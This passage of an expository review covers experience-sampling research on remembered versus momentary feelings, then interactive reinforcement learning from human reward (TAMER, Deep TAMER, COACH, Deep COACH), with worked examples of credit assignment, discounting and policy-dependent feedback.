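| Happiest day | 0.19* | −0.07 | 0.15* |
| Last day | 0.14* | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Happiest week | 0.17* | −0.04 | 0.21* |
| Last week | 0.13* | 0.20* | 0.05 |

When the peak and end are single ratings, answers to the vaguest question show both a peak and an end effect, answers about the past four weeks show only an end effect, and estimates of the average show neither. This fits the theory that people answer a vague question quickly and intuitively, based on whatever stands out. A competing theory predicts the reverse, because people asked how they feel in general may consult their image of themselves instead of particular memories. But the first theory also fits badly when the peak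 is a whole day or week, since people who tried to estimate their average still gave extra weight to their best week.

Some of the pattern may reflect limits of the statistical analysis. All 1,889 people answered the general question but only 411 and 374 answered the others, so a small effect could be significant in the first column and not in the rest. The happiest single rating averaged 5.49 on a six-point scale. Most people had evidently been close to the top at least once in four weeks, so their peaks differed too little to explain much. The happiest week makes up about a quarter of the record and correlates with the overall average at 0.89, so a regression can hardly separate the two.

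None of these additions explained much. Adding the peak and end to the average raised the explained variation by less than three percentage points at most. The results also varied with the feeling, and Scharbert and colleagues found no end effect for stress. Over periods as long as a month, then, the average is a good first guess at what people will remember. Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt prompted 640 people in relationships five times a day for two or four weeks. The average again described later judgments best, although several other summaries did almost as well.

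Wording had a larger effect on how much people exaggerated. Those asked about the past four weeks remembered being 0.33 standard deviations happier than their average rating, and 1.20 more anxious. The spring-break study found the same pattern in a much smaller sample. When the question asked for their average answer, the gap for happiness hardly changed (0.35), but the gap for anxiety fell to 0.67 and the gap for stress fell from 1.13 to 0.46. Asking for an average could therefore reduce the exaggeration, at least for unpleasant feelings. But these people had spent four weeks answering prompts and had some idea of their usual answer, which a traveller who had never rated anything would have to guess.

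### What repeated prompts cost

Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021), in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, randomly assigned 313 students to three or nine prompts a day for a week. Students with nine prompts found the study more of a burden, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.01 for those with three. The difference is large relative to the variation among students (0.83 standard deviations), but both averages were near the bottom of the scale. The two groups answered almost the same share of their prompts, 71 percent with three a day and 68 percent with nine.

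In a second experiment, Hasselhorn and colleagues had 282 students answer either 33 or 82 questions three times a day for two weeks, which took about 1.7 or 3.9 minutes each time. Students given the long version did not find it more burdensome or miss more prompts, but their reported moods varied less from one prompt to the next and were less closely related to how sociable they had been. They may have been answering with less care, which counting completed questionnaires would not have revealed.

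People typically answer about 79 percent of prompts, according to m-Path's *Predictors of response compliance in ESM / EMA research*, although this varies greatly between studies. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2022) compared 488 studies and found lower response rates in those with more prompts or more days. The extra prompts may not be the cause, since long and short studies may differ in other ways, and Hasselhorn's first experiment suggests that frequency alone does little harm over a week. *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology* cites a meta-analysis in which only 53 percent of those invited agreed to take part. If those who agree answer 79 percent of their prompts, the researchers have about 42 percent of the moments they hoped to sample.

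Missed prompts matter most when people miss them because of what they are doing. Suppose a student's happiness is 3 at five of the day's seven prompts and 6 at the other two, which she misses because she is snorkelling and her device is in a locker. Her true average is 3.9, but the recorded average is 3. If she later remembers the day as a 4, she will seem to have exaggerated, although she is almost right. A friend who was too seasick to answer some prompts would seem to exaggerate how unpleasant the day was, even if she remembered it accurately. Such missed prompts could explain part of the gap that Wirtz and colleagues attribute to memory.

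The answers people do give may change as a study goes on. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that 706 American adults took 32 percent less time to answer by the end of a week, and that most of the drop came in the first nine prompts. Practice probably explains much of this. But Stone and colleagues also describe a study with 49 prompts over seven days, the same rate as on the spring-break trips, in which the share of answers too fast to be careful rose from 3 to 8 percent. In a small interview study, people who had answered prompts for many months had drifted towards neutral answers. Such a drift would make live ratings flatter than the experience, and memories would look more exaggerated by comparison.

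At the end of the study in *Investigating dynamics in attentive and inattentive responding together with their contextual correlates*, 51 of 67 participants said they would prefer fewer days if they took part in a similar study again, and 34 said they would prefer fewer prompts a day.

Prompts can also change the feelings they are meant to record, an effect called reactivity. Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024), in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, looked for this in the 313 students who had received three or nine prompts a day. Over the week, the students became more confident about what mood they were in, but the mood itself showed no consistent trend. Nine prompts had no more effect than three. Because every student received prompts, some of the new confidence may have come from getting used to the questions. Ottenstein and colleagues also review earlier work,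 most of which found no reactivity in positive or negative feelings, pain or stress. Exceptions include studies in which alcohol use and suicidal thoughts among teenagers increased.

These studies mostly track whether feelings drift over days of prompting. They don't test whether prompts change how people remember the whole period, as continuous rating changed people's overall judgments in Ariely's vice experiment. If seven prompts a day shift a traveller's memory towards the average of her answers, live and remembered ratings will agree more closely in a study than among ordinary holidaymakers. Wirtz and colleagues gave every student a device, so they had no unprompted travellers for comparison.

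## TAMER: training an agent by pressing reward keys

Unlike a film that viewers rate with dials, an agent can change what it does next because of a rating, so a person who rates it live is also teaching it. Knox and Stone (2008) introduced one of the simplest ways to do this in *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key when she likes what it does and another when she doesn't. She needs no programming skills.

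Knox and Stone first used TAMER to teach agents Tetris, a game in which blocks of different shapes fall onto a pile and a row disappears once it is full. At each turn, the agent has a list of places where the next piece could go. It describes the effect of each placement with 22 numbers, such as the changes in column heights and in the number of holes. A reward model uses these numbers to predict how much the trainer would reward each placement, and the agent chooses the one with the highest prediction. If she then presses a key, the system corrects the model:

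$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w \cdot f)\,f$$

Here f is the list of numbers describing the placement, w is a list of weights, w · f is the reward the model predicted, h is the reward the trainer gave, and α controls how much one press changes the weights. If the model predicted 0.2 and the trainer pressed the reward key once (+1), the error is 0.8, and the update raises the model's predictions for similar placements. If she presses nothing, the weights stay the same, because she may be satisfied, distracted or out of the room. The agent can keep playing without her, using the latest model.

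A TAMER agent normally makes no special effort to try new actions. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that a good trainer makes this unnecessary. Punishment lowers the agent's predicted reward for a bad action until another action looks better, and the agent tries that instead. This fails when the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

### Why TAMER ignores future reward

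Most reinforcement learning agents add up present and future reward, but TAMER sets the discount factor γ to 0, so only the reward for the current action matters. This assumes that a person who presses a key has already considered where the action will lead. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a trainer who punishes a checkers move that loses no pieces, because she knows it will end badly. Adding up her presses would count the later moves twice, as with the laundry robot.

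Setting γ to 0 makes learning much easier because the system only has to learn which key a person would press for a given action in a given state. This is supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples, and it doesn't require working out how an early move contributed to a distant result.

TAMER also depends less on where the trainer sets the zero point of the scale than a sum of pain ratings does. Only the order of the predictions within each state matters, so a generous trainer who adds one point to every rating teaches the same behaviour as a strict one. When ratings are summed, moving the zero point can change which episode comes out best, as in the earlier example of episodes A and B.

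### Matching presses to actions

The Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers had time to respond to each placement. The 2008 system therefore assigned every press to a single action. The agent waited a turn for the trainer's response, so it could repeat a bad move once before the punishment took effect.

Other tasks are too fast for this. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a simulated car is stuck between two hills and has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. The agent chooses a new action about every 0.15 seconds, so several actions go by before a trainer can respond to any of them. In their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone assume that each press refers to just one recent step, and give every step a share equal to the probability that it was the one:

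$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} p(x)\,dx$$

Step i began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, and p(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds.

Suppose a trainer's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, each step lasts 0.25 seconds, and she presses the reward key at 1.00 second. She must be responding to something that happened between 0.20 and 0.80 seconds. Each step's share of the credit for the reward is its overlap with that window divided by the window's 0.6-second length.

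| Step (seconds) | Overlap with the window | Share of the press |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.25 | 0.05 | 0.083 |
| 0.25–0.50 | 0.25 | 0.417 |
| 0.50–0.75 | 0.25 | 0.417 |
| 0.75–1.00 | 0.05 | 0.083 |

The system then compares the press with the average of its predictions for the four steps, weighted by these shares. If it predicted 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the weighted average is 0.43. The press was worth 1, so the prediction was 0.57 too low, and the correction falls mainly on the two middle steps. If the trainer was really responding to only one of them, the system wrongly credits the other as well. Such mistakes should largely cancel out over many presses, unless the same two actions nearly always occur together.

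The result depends on the delays the designer assumes. Knox and colleagues proposed a gamma distribution, a curve that rises quickly and then tails off, based on an experiment in which William Hockley timed people as they searched a display and pressed a button. For Mountain Car, however, Knox and Stone used a flat window from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. These delays are far shorter than the lags of three seconds or more in the study of people rating emotions on video.

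### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained the Tetris agents, of whom five knew artificial intelligence well and four had no background in computer science. Each did two practice runs, and Knox and Stone report the results of the third. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. The closest comparable program, which learned from the game's own score, needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other programs eventually did far better. The best cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games but had learned almost nothing in its first 500.

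Human feedback therefore gave the agents a quick start, but they improved little after the third game. The average for the ninth game was higher mainly because one agent cleared 809 lines. Knox and Stone suspected that their learning method caused the low peak, and later results suggest that they were at least partly right. Knox and Stone's *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* reports an improved agent that performs five to ten times as well, though the evidence is anecdotal. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, by Li, Hung and colleagues, agents that described the board with 46 numbers cleared an average of 926.5 lines with the ordinary training interface.

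The comparison with other programs also counts only the agent's games, leaving out the trainers' two practice runs and any earlier knowledge of Tetris. That is fair if the aim is to spare an expensive robot from wear, but less fair as a measure of total effort.

Nineteen people trained the Mountain Car agents for three runs of 20 episodes each, with the first run as practice. Knox and Stone compared the results with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They had tuned one version to do well over the first 3 episodes and the other over the first 20. On average, the human-trained agents reached the goal faster than the first version throughout, and faster than the second until it caught up after five episodes. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes.

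### Deep TAMER on Atari Bowling

The original TAMER works when a programmer has already chosen useful descriptions, such as column heights, but it has trouble with raw images. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The network's input was the two most recent screens, or 51,200 numbers. Before the human training began, they taught part of the network to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers, so the network had less to learn from the trainer. The system also stored every key press and reused it many times.

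Nine people played two games themselves, practised training for 10 minutes and then trained a fresh agent for 15. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' own scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that bowled better than they did. Nine other people used the original TAMER with the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. The result was impressive in 2017, when several leading reinforcement learning programs scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270 even after days of training, but Warnell and colleagues tested only one game.

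Training was fast, but it required sustained attention. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 steps, and the game ran at 20 steps per second, so they pressed a key roughly every 1.25 seconds for 15 minutes.

Deep TAMER also assigns credit differently, by comparing the press with the prediction for each step separately and giving more weight to the steps the trainer is more likely to have meant. In the example above, the errors would be 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, weighted by the same four shares. The prediction for every step in the window therefore moves towards the full value of the press, whereas the original TAMER only requires the weighted average of the predictions to match it.

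The assumed delays have varied widely between experiments:

| Task | Time between actions | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | More than 1 second | None: each press goes to one action |
| Mountain Car | About 0.15 seconds | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds |
| A small maze that Knox and Stone used later | About 0.8 seconds | 0.15 to 0.4 seconds |
| Atari Bowling | About 0.05 seconds | 0.2 to 4 seconds |

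Warnell and colleagues also tried the gamma distribution on Bowling, with eight trainers. The flat window worked better (they give its lower limit as 0.28 seconds in this comparison). They think this is because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, usually two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The flat window gives a little over half of the credit to the period from two to four seconds before a key press, whereas the gamma distribution gives it less than 2 percent. The longer window seems to have helped because it covered the actions trainers were judging, even though it spread each press over about 76 steps.

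### Is a press a forecast?

If TAMER's premise is right, a trainer who presses a reward key is partly forecasting how things will go after the agent's action. That forecast can be wrong in a way that a patient's pain rating can't, because the patient is reporting something she already feels. For example, a weak checkers player might punish a clever sacrifice because she doesn't see that it wins the game, and the agent would learn to avoid that move.

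Knox and colleagues call the premise a conjecture that they have not tested directly, though the success in Tetris seems to them to support it. But a Tetris placement that leaves holes looks bad at once and also causes trouble later, so a trainer who judged only how tidy the pile looked, without thinking ahead, could have trained a decent agent too. A better test would use a task in which good moves look bad at first.

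The Bowling trainers seem to have avoided forecasting where they could, waiting for the pins to fall before they judged the result. They were rating each throw retrospectively, but their presses were still momentary ratings of the game, which was still going on. This suggests that people may prefer to see an outcome before judging it if it arrives within a few seconds. When it takes longer, as in checkers, they have to guess or give up on live feedback.

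Some presses are about actions that haven't happened yet. Knox and colleagues compare this to a dog owner who shouts "No!" when her dog stares at a cupcake, because she expects the dog to eat it. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had already questioned whether human reward is compatible with the usual kind, and studied how untrained people teach a simulated robot. In a kitchen experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal that Knox and colleagues describe, people could click on an object to give the robot a reward related to that object. Fifteen of 18 rewarded it for an empty bowl or tray that it had never touched, apparently to encourage it to pick the object up. A delay window covers only past actions, so TAMER would credit such a press to whatever the robot had just done.

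Trainers may also press a key to reward improvement. Someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall might at first reward it for walking towards the wall, and later only for touching the circle. Knox and colleagues expect trainers to raise their standards for agents in the same way, so an action could earn a reward early in training and nothing later. In TAMER, recent presses gradually override older ones, whereas COACH, a later method, is based on the assumption that feedback depends on the agent's current behavior.

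### When praise adds up

Adding up forecasts can do more harm than counting the same success twice. Suppose a robot is one step from its goal. Its trainer gives +3 for reaching the goal, +1 for any other step towards it and nothing for a step away. The robot can finish now, or it can step back and forth forever and collect +1 on every second step. The value of the second plan is

$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

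| Discount factor γ | Finish now | Step back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 49.7 |
| 1 | 3 | No limit |

When γ is 0.9 or more, the robot does better by never arriving. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. A very strict trainer can cause the opposite problem, where the agent quits early to escape further punishment.

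The trainer could break the loop by punishing every step back, but most people praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or Mountain Car. Of these, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. The 45 included all eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines per game.

To test what would happen if agents added up this praise, Knox and Stone took the reward models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers and had new agents maximise the predicted reward with different discount factors. When γ was 1, agents using any of the 19 models got the worst possible score because the car didn't reach the goal within the 400 steps allowed. When γ was 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the models. Yet every model predicted more total reward per episode at a γ of 1 than at 0. There is a good case that the sum of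 momentary ratings measures how bad a painful episode was, but here the highest totals came from episodes in which the agent failed.

These models were fixed, however, while a real trainer might stop praising a car that kept going round in circles. The original trainers had also worked with agents that considered only immediate reward, and might have pressed the keys differently for other agents.

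Knox and Stone therefore ran another experiment with live trainers. They recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell maze, and randomly assigned each person an agent with one of the five discount factors in the table above. Among the 42 people whose data they kept, success declined steadily as γ rose, and the difference in success between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006). Some trainers adapted. With γ at 0.99 or 1, most gave more punishment than reward, and one person whose agent had a γ of 0.9 complained that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one loop that would earn endless reward.

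One remedy is to let the agent keep receiving reward after it reaches the goal. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) repeated the maze experiment with 107 trainers, but sent the robot back to the start each time it found the water and let later rewards count towards earlier actions. Agents then did about equally well at every discount factor below 1.

This version also showed a drawback of setting γ to 0. Knox and Stone blocked the usual path near the end for agents that had learned to reach the goal reliably. Of the 19 agents with a γ of 0.99, nine found another way. None of those with a γ of 0 or 0.7 did. An agent that considers only the next press can learn what to do in each cell but not what the trainer ultimately wants, so she has to teach it again when the path changes.

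Adding up human reward can therefore work, at least in a small maze where the agent can quickly recalculate the value of every cell. In larger tasks, agents usually have to concentrate on states near the current one. When Knox and Stone imposed a similar limit, praise made familiar cells look better than unexplored ones, and the median number of steps to first reach the goal rose from 70 to 250.

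### Fewer presses as the session goes on

In the 2008 Tetris experiment, trainers gave more feedback with each game up to the third, as the games got longer. The amount then fell sharply, although the games stayed about as long. By the end of the fifth game, most trainers had stopped giving feedback and said they didn't think they could train the agent to play any better. Knox and colleagues mention that Cobot, a program that learned from people's reactions in an online community, also received less feedback over time, even though it was learning to do what people preferred.

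Silence can therefore mean that the trainer is satisfied rather than tired, but key presses alone don't distinguish the two. The original TAMER takes a cautious approach and learns nothing from silence. In the later maze experiments, the system updated its model at every step and counted a step without feedback as zero. An agent trained this way could learn to treat good behaviour as neutral just because its trainer had stopped praising it.

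Li and colleagues tested whether a different interface could keep trainers involved. They analysed data from 51 people who trained Tetris agents online, as often as they liked over seven days. One group used the ordinary interface. A second also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and a third saw a chart of how uncertain the agent was about each placement.

| Interface | Feedback compared with the ordinary interface | Average lines cleared per game after training |
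|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 926.5 |
| Shows performance | 165 percent more | 1,241.8 |
| Shows uncertainty | 390 percent more | 645.1 |

Both charts led people to train for longer and give more feedback. With the uncertainty chart, feedback also declined much more slowly over the session. The group that gave the most feedback trained the worst agents, but the differences in lines cleared are not statistically significant, so the charts may not have affected performance at all. Either way, this result is not evidence that more key presses alone make a better agent.

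How the system calculated uncertainty may explain why the extra feedback didn't help. It measured how much the current board differed from boards the trainer had already given feedback on. Pressing either key on an unfamiliar board therefore lowered the uncertainty for similar boards, even if the judgment was wrong. Li and colleagues found that people with this chart spread their feedback over a wider range of boards, including piles with a hump in the middle, which they think were of little use for learning. They suggest that the trainers were trying to shrink the bars rather than improve the agent's play.

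Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, studied what affects how often people give feedback. In one experiment, as Li and colleagues describe it, the agent chose actions it rated as worse whenever feedback became sparse. People responded by pressing the keys more often, but their agents performed worse than ordinary TAMER agents.

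## COACH: feedback that depends on what the learner already does

Trainers who praise an agent less as a session goes on may be tired, or they may have come to expect good behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested the second possibility by having people rate the same step after seeing different behaviour.

The researchers recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step, the trainer moved a slider marked with punishments (a mild electric shock, scolding) and rewards (praise, treats). The researchers coded the slider's position from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing.

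Each dog made three attempts. In the first two, a "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but made a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third attempt every dog made the detour, whatever feedback it had received. The table shows how people rated the first step of that detour.

| Behaviour in the first two attempts | Mean rating | Median rating |
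|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog tended to reward the step, and the others tended to punish it. Tiredness cannot easily explain this, because everyone had watched two short attempts and the ratings differed in sign as well as size. The researchers had told people beforehand whether their dog was bad, alright or good, so the label may have influenced them as much as the dog's behaviour did. Ratings also varied widely within each group, and the paper does not report how many people took part.

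MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent, because it depends on what the learner usually does. This is a problem for any method that treats a rating as a fixed property of a state and an action, as TAMER's reward model does. Suppose a trainer rates the detour 24 when her dog still usually crosses the green squares, and −23.5 once the detour has become routine. A model that averages the two ratings predicts about zero, which wrongly implies that she is indifferent to the detour.

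### Better than usual

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here π is the agent's current policy. Q is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows π. V is the total it can expect if it follows π from s onward, so V is the average of the Q values in that state, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action.

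Suppose the laundry robot can either tuck in a sleeve, which is worth 10, or leave it hanging out, which is worth 0.

| Chance that the robot tucks in the sleeve | V | Advantage of tucking it in | Advantage of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | −9 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

An owner who rated by advantage would warmly praise a clumsy robot for tucking in a sleeve but say nothing when a reliable one did the same. A robot that did everything right could finish the basket without praise. The advantage averages zero at every level of skill. When the robot is right 20 percent of the time, its average is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0, and at 90 percent it is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. The sum of these ratings therefore wouldn't measure how well the robot had folded the laundry. A sum of pain ratings is meaningful only if zero always means the same thing, but here zero means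 "as good as usual", which changes whenever the robot improves.

The advantage also matches what professional animal trainers learn to do. They reduce praise for a good action as the animal adopts it, and respond more strongly to bigger changes. They may also reward a mediocre action at first and punish it later. For example, if the robot could also tuck the sleeve in loosely, for a value of 4, the advantage of doing so would be 4 for a robot that nearly always left the sleeve out, and −6 for one that nearly always tucked it in properly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea beyond human feedback to any training signal defined relative to the learner's current competence.

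The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. For a dog that always makes the detour, the first step of the detour has an advantage of zero, yet people rated it −18.3. For a dog that used to take the shortest route, the advantage is negative, so the formula predicts a lower rating. The actual rating was slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. People seem to have compared the dog both with its past behavior and with the route they wanted.

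A longer experiment also shows that praise does not disappear when the formula predicts it should. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), 41 people trained a virtual dog over 13 "game days". The dog improved over the first four days and then performed perfectly for seven, regardless of the feedback. Ratings for correct steps on the way to the goal fell steadily, by about 0.05 a day on a scale from −1 to 1. On day 12 they still averaged 0.43, close to the 0.5 that stood for "Good dog!". At that rate they would have taken about nine more days to reach zero, if they ever did. People may keep praising out of politeness, or because they worry that the dog will forget.

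Rating by advantage also requires the trainer to know how the agent usually behaves, which people seem to be good at. Each day, the participants in this experiment also rated the dog's ability, and over the first five days their ratings correlated with the dog's true probability of choosing correctly (0.93 on average). They were worse at judging how much the dog had improved since the day before (0.49).

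### How COACH learns from a press

MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), around the advantage. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one part of the program chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates whether each turned out better or worse than expected. In COACH a person takes the critic's place, and her feedback changes the policy directly:

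$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Here θ is the list of numbers that determines the policy, f is the feedback and α controls the size of each change. ∇ gives the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a), the probability of the action, corrects for the agent getting more ratings for actions it takes more often.

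Suppose a single number (the log odds) controls whether the robot tucks in the sleeve, and α is 0.05. When the robot is right 20 percent of the time, a rating of 8 raises that chance to about 26 percent. When it is right 90 percent of the time, a rating of 1 raises the chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A rating of zero changes nothing, so the robot keeps a good habit after its owner stops praising it.

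Human learners often behave this way too. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a student whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. If the student only wanted the praise, he would stop writing that way once the mentor no longer read his work, but if he took the praise as information about good writing, he would carry on.

If feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. It still does so if the trainer adds or subtracts an amount that depends only on the state, as long as each rating applies to a single step. A strict trainer and a generous one can therefore teach the same policy, and a trainer can raise her standard during the session without misleading the agent, provided she applies the new standard to every action the agent might take in that state. This guarantee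 applies to trainers who follow the formula, but the dog experiments suggest that people follow it only roughly.

### Reaching back to earlier steps

A trainer cannot rate every step of a fast robot, and her ratings arrive late. COACH deals with both problems by keeping an eligibility trace, a decaying record of recent steps:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}{\pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})} \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, e$$

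At each step, the program multiplies the old trace e by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, and adds the action the agent took d steps ago. The delay d allows for the trainer's reaction time. When feedback arrives, the program strengthens or weakens all the actions in the trace, with the largest changes to the most recent ones.

In their robot experiments, MacGlashan and colleagues set d to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, and used a λ of 0.95 for ordinary presses. This gives about 60 percent of the credit to steps between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before the press, the usual estimate of human reaction time, and about 6 percent to steps more than two seconds before it. These settings would suit a trainer who responds at once, but not the Bowling trainers who waited to see how many pins fell.

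They used a λ of 0.9999 for a special large reward. At the robot's speed, a step's weight then takes nearly four minutes to fall by half. Each training session lasted less than two minutes, so one press of the button for this reward reinforced almost everything the robot had done since the session began. The trainer pressed it after the robot had reached its destination and stopped, so it worked much like a judgment of the whole session so far. Feedback given during training therefore doesn't have to be fine-grained, even when the trainer gives it with a single button.

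### Five lessons for a TurtleBot

The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it chose to go forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or stay still. One of the researchers trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller, giving +1, −1 or the special reward of +4. The robot had to respond to a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top, and the researchers had designed its vision software to detect both.

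COACH learned all five behaviours they tried:

| Behaviour | What the robot had to do | Did TAMER learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach a distant ball and back away from a near one | Yes |
| Hide | Back away from a near ball and turn away from a distant one | Yes |
| Ball following | Go to the ball | Yes |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder | No |
| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder | No |

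For the last behaviour, the trainer borrowed a technique called lure training, which involved teaching the robot to follow the ball, using the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressing +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER could not learn this way because it does not apply one reward to a long series of actions.

TAMER also tended to forget what it had learned. In one demonstration, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near the ball by rapidly pressing the reward button many times, and then to move forward when it saw the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying still, so a single press was less than it predicted and lowered the prediction. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

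This is useful evidence that the method can work on a real robot, but the only trainer was an expert who knew how COACH worked and deliberately praised less as the robot improved. TAMER might never have forgotten what it had learned if an untrained owner had kept praising it in the same way.

In simulations by MacGlashan and colleagues, how well an algorithm learned depended heavily on the style of feedback. The researchers trained three algorithms to cross a grid using three kinds of computer-generated feedback, and ran each combination 99 times. One of the algorithms was Q-learning, a standard method that adds up future reward.

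| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the goal, penalty for forbidden squares | Best | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
| Extra praise for every correct step | Failed | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| Advantage | Struggled, and 14 percent of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | 29 percent of runs never improved | Best |

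Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, so COACH is a better choice than TAMER only to the extent that real trainers rate by advantage.

### Deep COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapts COACH to learn from raw images in Minecraft. Two of the researchers taught an agent to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Teaching each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. They slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react.

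The original COACH did much worse with the same images. It sometimes gave one action such a high probability that no amount of negative feedback could change its behaviour. Deep COACH includes a term that keeps the probabilities of different actions fairly close together, so a few presses can visibly change what the agent does. Arumugam and colleagues point out that a trainer who sees no response will get frustrated and may give up.

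The trainers gave less feedback as the agents improved, and had almost stopped towards the end of the patrol task. They gave mostly criticism, whereas nearly all the TAMER trainers in Knox and Stone's data gave more reward than punishment. But Arumugam and colleagues used trainers who had designed the algorithm, and left tests with ordinary users for later.

Deep COACH stores each feedback press with up to ten of the preceding steps and learns from it repeatedly to get more out of it. This reuse fits poorly with COACH's premise that feedback depends on what the agent already does. A trainer praises a clumsy agent's first correct turn because it is better than usual, but the program may reuse that praise after correct turns have become usual, when the trainer would say nothing. Arumugam and colleagues adjust for changes in the agent's action probabilities, but not for the trainer's standard,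 which may have changed too.

A related problem affects D-COACH, a separate method in which people tell a robot how to change an action instead of rating it. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) explains that D-COACH keeps only recent corrections, and that a later version avoids outdated data by learning to predict what correction a person would give to the robot's current behaviour.

### When trainers mean different things

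In another of Ho and colleagues' experiments, 39 people each rated one step by each of 24 dogs, so they had no earlier behaviour to compare it with. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Sixteen rewarded almost any step onto the permitted path, even in the wrong direction, and eight fitted neither pattern. A designer can't know in advance which kind of trainer an agent will get.

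Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, therefore asked whether COACH would still learn the best policy under each of three kinds of feedback. The trainer could rate only the immediate result of an action (reward feedback), say whether the action was the one she wanted (policy feedback), or compare the action with the agent's usual behaviour (advantage feedback).

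They conclude that COACH can behave suboptimally under all three. Their main objection is that it ignores the discount factor γ. In their example, an agent can go right for an immediate reward of 10, or left for a reward of 4 followed by one of 10. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH acts as if γ were 1, so it may go left even when the designer has set γ to 0.5, which makes going left worth only 9.

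This argument works for reward feedback, and Shah and colleagues apply it to policy feedback too. But in their detailed analysis of advantage feedback, they accept the original argument that COACH should converge, which contradicts their overall conclusion. COACH could still have a problem in practice because it gives early and late steps equal weight. If the same few numbers control behaviour in many states, that weighting can affect which compromise the agent reaches.

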